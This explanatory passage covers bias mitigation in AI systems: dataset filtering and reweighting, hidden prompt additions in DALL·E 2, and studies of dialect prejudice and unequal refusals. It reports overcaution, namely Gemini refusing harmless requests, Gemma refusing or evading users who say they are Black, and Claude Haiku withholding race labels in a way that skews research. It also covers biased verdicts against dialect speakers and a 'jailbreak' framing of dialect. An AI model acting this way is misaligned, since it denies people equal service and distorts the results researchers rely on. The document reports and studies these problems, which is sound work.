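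OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had made scarcer. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, images like it are four times as common there (0.8/0.2), so the image gets a weight of 4. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1 percent of their original values. The model's output also became much more like that of the unfiltered model, including whatever bias the unfiltered data had. Reweighting can restore a group's share, but it doesn't restore the images that the filter removed.

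### Rules that add variety

In July 2022, OpenAI began adding a race and gender to DALL·E 2 requests that described a person without giving either, in proportions based on the world's population. In its own tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes how a researcher exposed the method, which OpenAI confirmed. He asked for a person holding a sign and ended the request where the sign's words would go. The picture showed a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK". Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique a "sticking plaster". It changes the pictures, but the model's old associations would return if OpenAI switched it off.

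Such a correction can go too far, as it did in Google's Gemini app. Google paused the app's ability to create images of people in February 2024, three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gives two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, but failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, including some about particular historical settings. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

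The right mix of people depends on the request. Varying race and gender makes sense for "a firefighter" but not for "a king of medieval Denmark", where the setting largely determines both even though the user specifies neither. A developer could add an exception for medieval Europe, but would then need others for every period, place and institution. A model that had learned who was present in each setting would need fewer such rules.

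### Dialect prejudice after feedback training

Feedback training can suppress a prejudice where people look for it and leave it in place elsewhere. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with various adjectives. They also asked the models about African Americans directly. The table shows ratings of the top adjectives from GPT-3, which was not trained on feedback, and its successor GPT-3.5, which was. Ratings run from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

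| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives for African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adjectives for writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is large, and the second is small enough to be due to chance. An auditor who named the group would have concluded that the problem was solved. The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second.

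More data would not necessarily have helped. Larger models predicted text in African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues argue that the models learned this prejudice from web text that stereotypes or mocks the dialect. Collecting more web text would bring in more of that material, so the added data would have to come from speakers of the dialect.

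*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), a follow-up study, had models rate the writers of matching tweets on a scale, either one at a time or in pairs. Dialect bias was stronger in pairs, which suggests that the usual test can understate the problem. A hiring tool that ranks applicants against each other could therefore be more biased than a test of single applications would indicate.

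### Refusals that depend on the user

Haq and Saldías looked for unequal refusals in two recent open models. They gave each model 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, based on Wikipedia, and asked for a one-sentence response. Some requests began with a self-description, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no self-description but were in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

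Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. Gemma failed to complete 1,743 sentences, but explicitly refused only 38 of them. The rest of its failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which a search for explicit refusals would have missed.

| Request | Evasive responses from Gemma |
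|---|---|
| Standard English, user claims to be Black | 630 |
| African American English, no self-description | 116 |
| Standard English, no self-description | 95 |
| Singlish, no self-description | 16 |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that bypasses the model's safety training. For African American English, the table supports a simpler explanation, which is that the self-description caused most of the evasiveness. Requests in standard English without a self-description got slightly fewer evasions than requests in the dialect. Some evasions may also have come from the model failing to interpret an unfinished sentence rather than from caution about race. Under either explanation, Black and white users who made identical requests still got unequal service.

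### Who goes missing when a model declines

Refusals can also distort research. When records do not include race, researchers often infer it from names, and some now use language models for this. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested this on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled only half of the voters, and 89 percent of those labels were correct.

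| | Voters in the sample | Left unlabeled | Labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,000 | 67.5% | 1,625 |
| Black | 5,000 | 75.0% | 1,250 |
| Hispanic | 5,000 | 18.2% | 4,090 |
| Asian | 2,998 | 29.4% | 2,117 |

Black voters make up 28 percent of these four groups but only 14 percent of those Haiku labeled. Haiku also mislabeled about a third of the Black voters it labeled. As a result, the Black share of the full sample, which includes 2,000 people from other groups, was 9.7 percent according to its labels, when the true share was 25 percent. An auditor who used these labels to measure a dataset's coverage could report a representation gap that did not exist.

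Haiku's labels also distorted comparisons between groups. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels put the difference at 10.3 years. Most of the error came from leaving out voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown". The Black voters in that group had an average age of 55, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so those who remained were too young. Giving each labeled Black voter more weight would not correct this, because their average age would still be too low. When Pipal and colleagues filled in the missing labels with a traditional name classifier, the age difference was nearly right, but the estimated difference in party registration got worse. Black voters were 53 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. Haiku's labels alone understated that difference by 19 points, and the combined labels understated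 it by 26.

Pipal and colleagues can't say whether safety training or uncertainty caused the missing labels, and their tests show signs of both. Adding the voter's county, which should make the task easier, reduced the share of voters Haiku labeled from about half to 31 percent, which looks like caution about identifiable people. In a trial with 200 names, presenting the task as academic research raised the share labeled from 50 to 82 percent, but accuracy fell from 80 to 61 percent, so many of the withheld answers would have been poor guesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, labeled 91 percent of the voters, and most of its errors were wrong labels rather than missing ones.

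### When a filter is the better choice

Speed is the clearest reason to use a filter. A Google engineer replied to Alciné's complaint about two hours after he posted it, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. A company can block a label almost as quickly, while collecting new photographs and retraining a model can take months. Rushed collection can also do harm. In 2019, contractors collecting more scans of dark-skinned faces for Google reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

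Better data also seldom reduces an error rate to zero. If a model mistook only one in a million photos of people for gorillas, it would still mislabel 1,000 out of a billion such photos. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team at Google after the incident, defended the block on the grounds that people rarely need an app to label a gorilla and a single mistake can do great harm.

Some harmful output comes from the slurs and open racism that are plentiful in web text, rather than from scarce data, and training on more web text exposes a model to more of both. Hofmann and colleagues credit data filtering and feedback training with keeping much of this out of models' answers, although the same methods did not catch the prejudice against dialect. Another reason to filter before training, according to OpenAI, is that teaching a model something later is much easier than making it forget.

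Mitchell supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". A developer has to keep testing the model with the filter off to know when to restore the label. Google would need to record how often the model still ranks "gorilla" first for photos of dark-skinned people, and compare that with the rate for everyone else.
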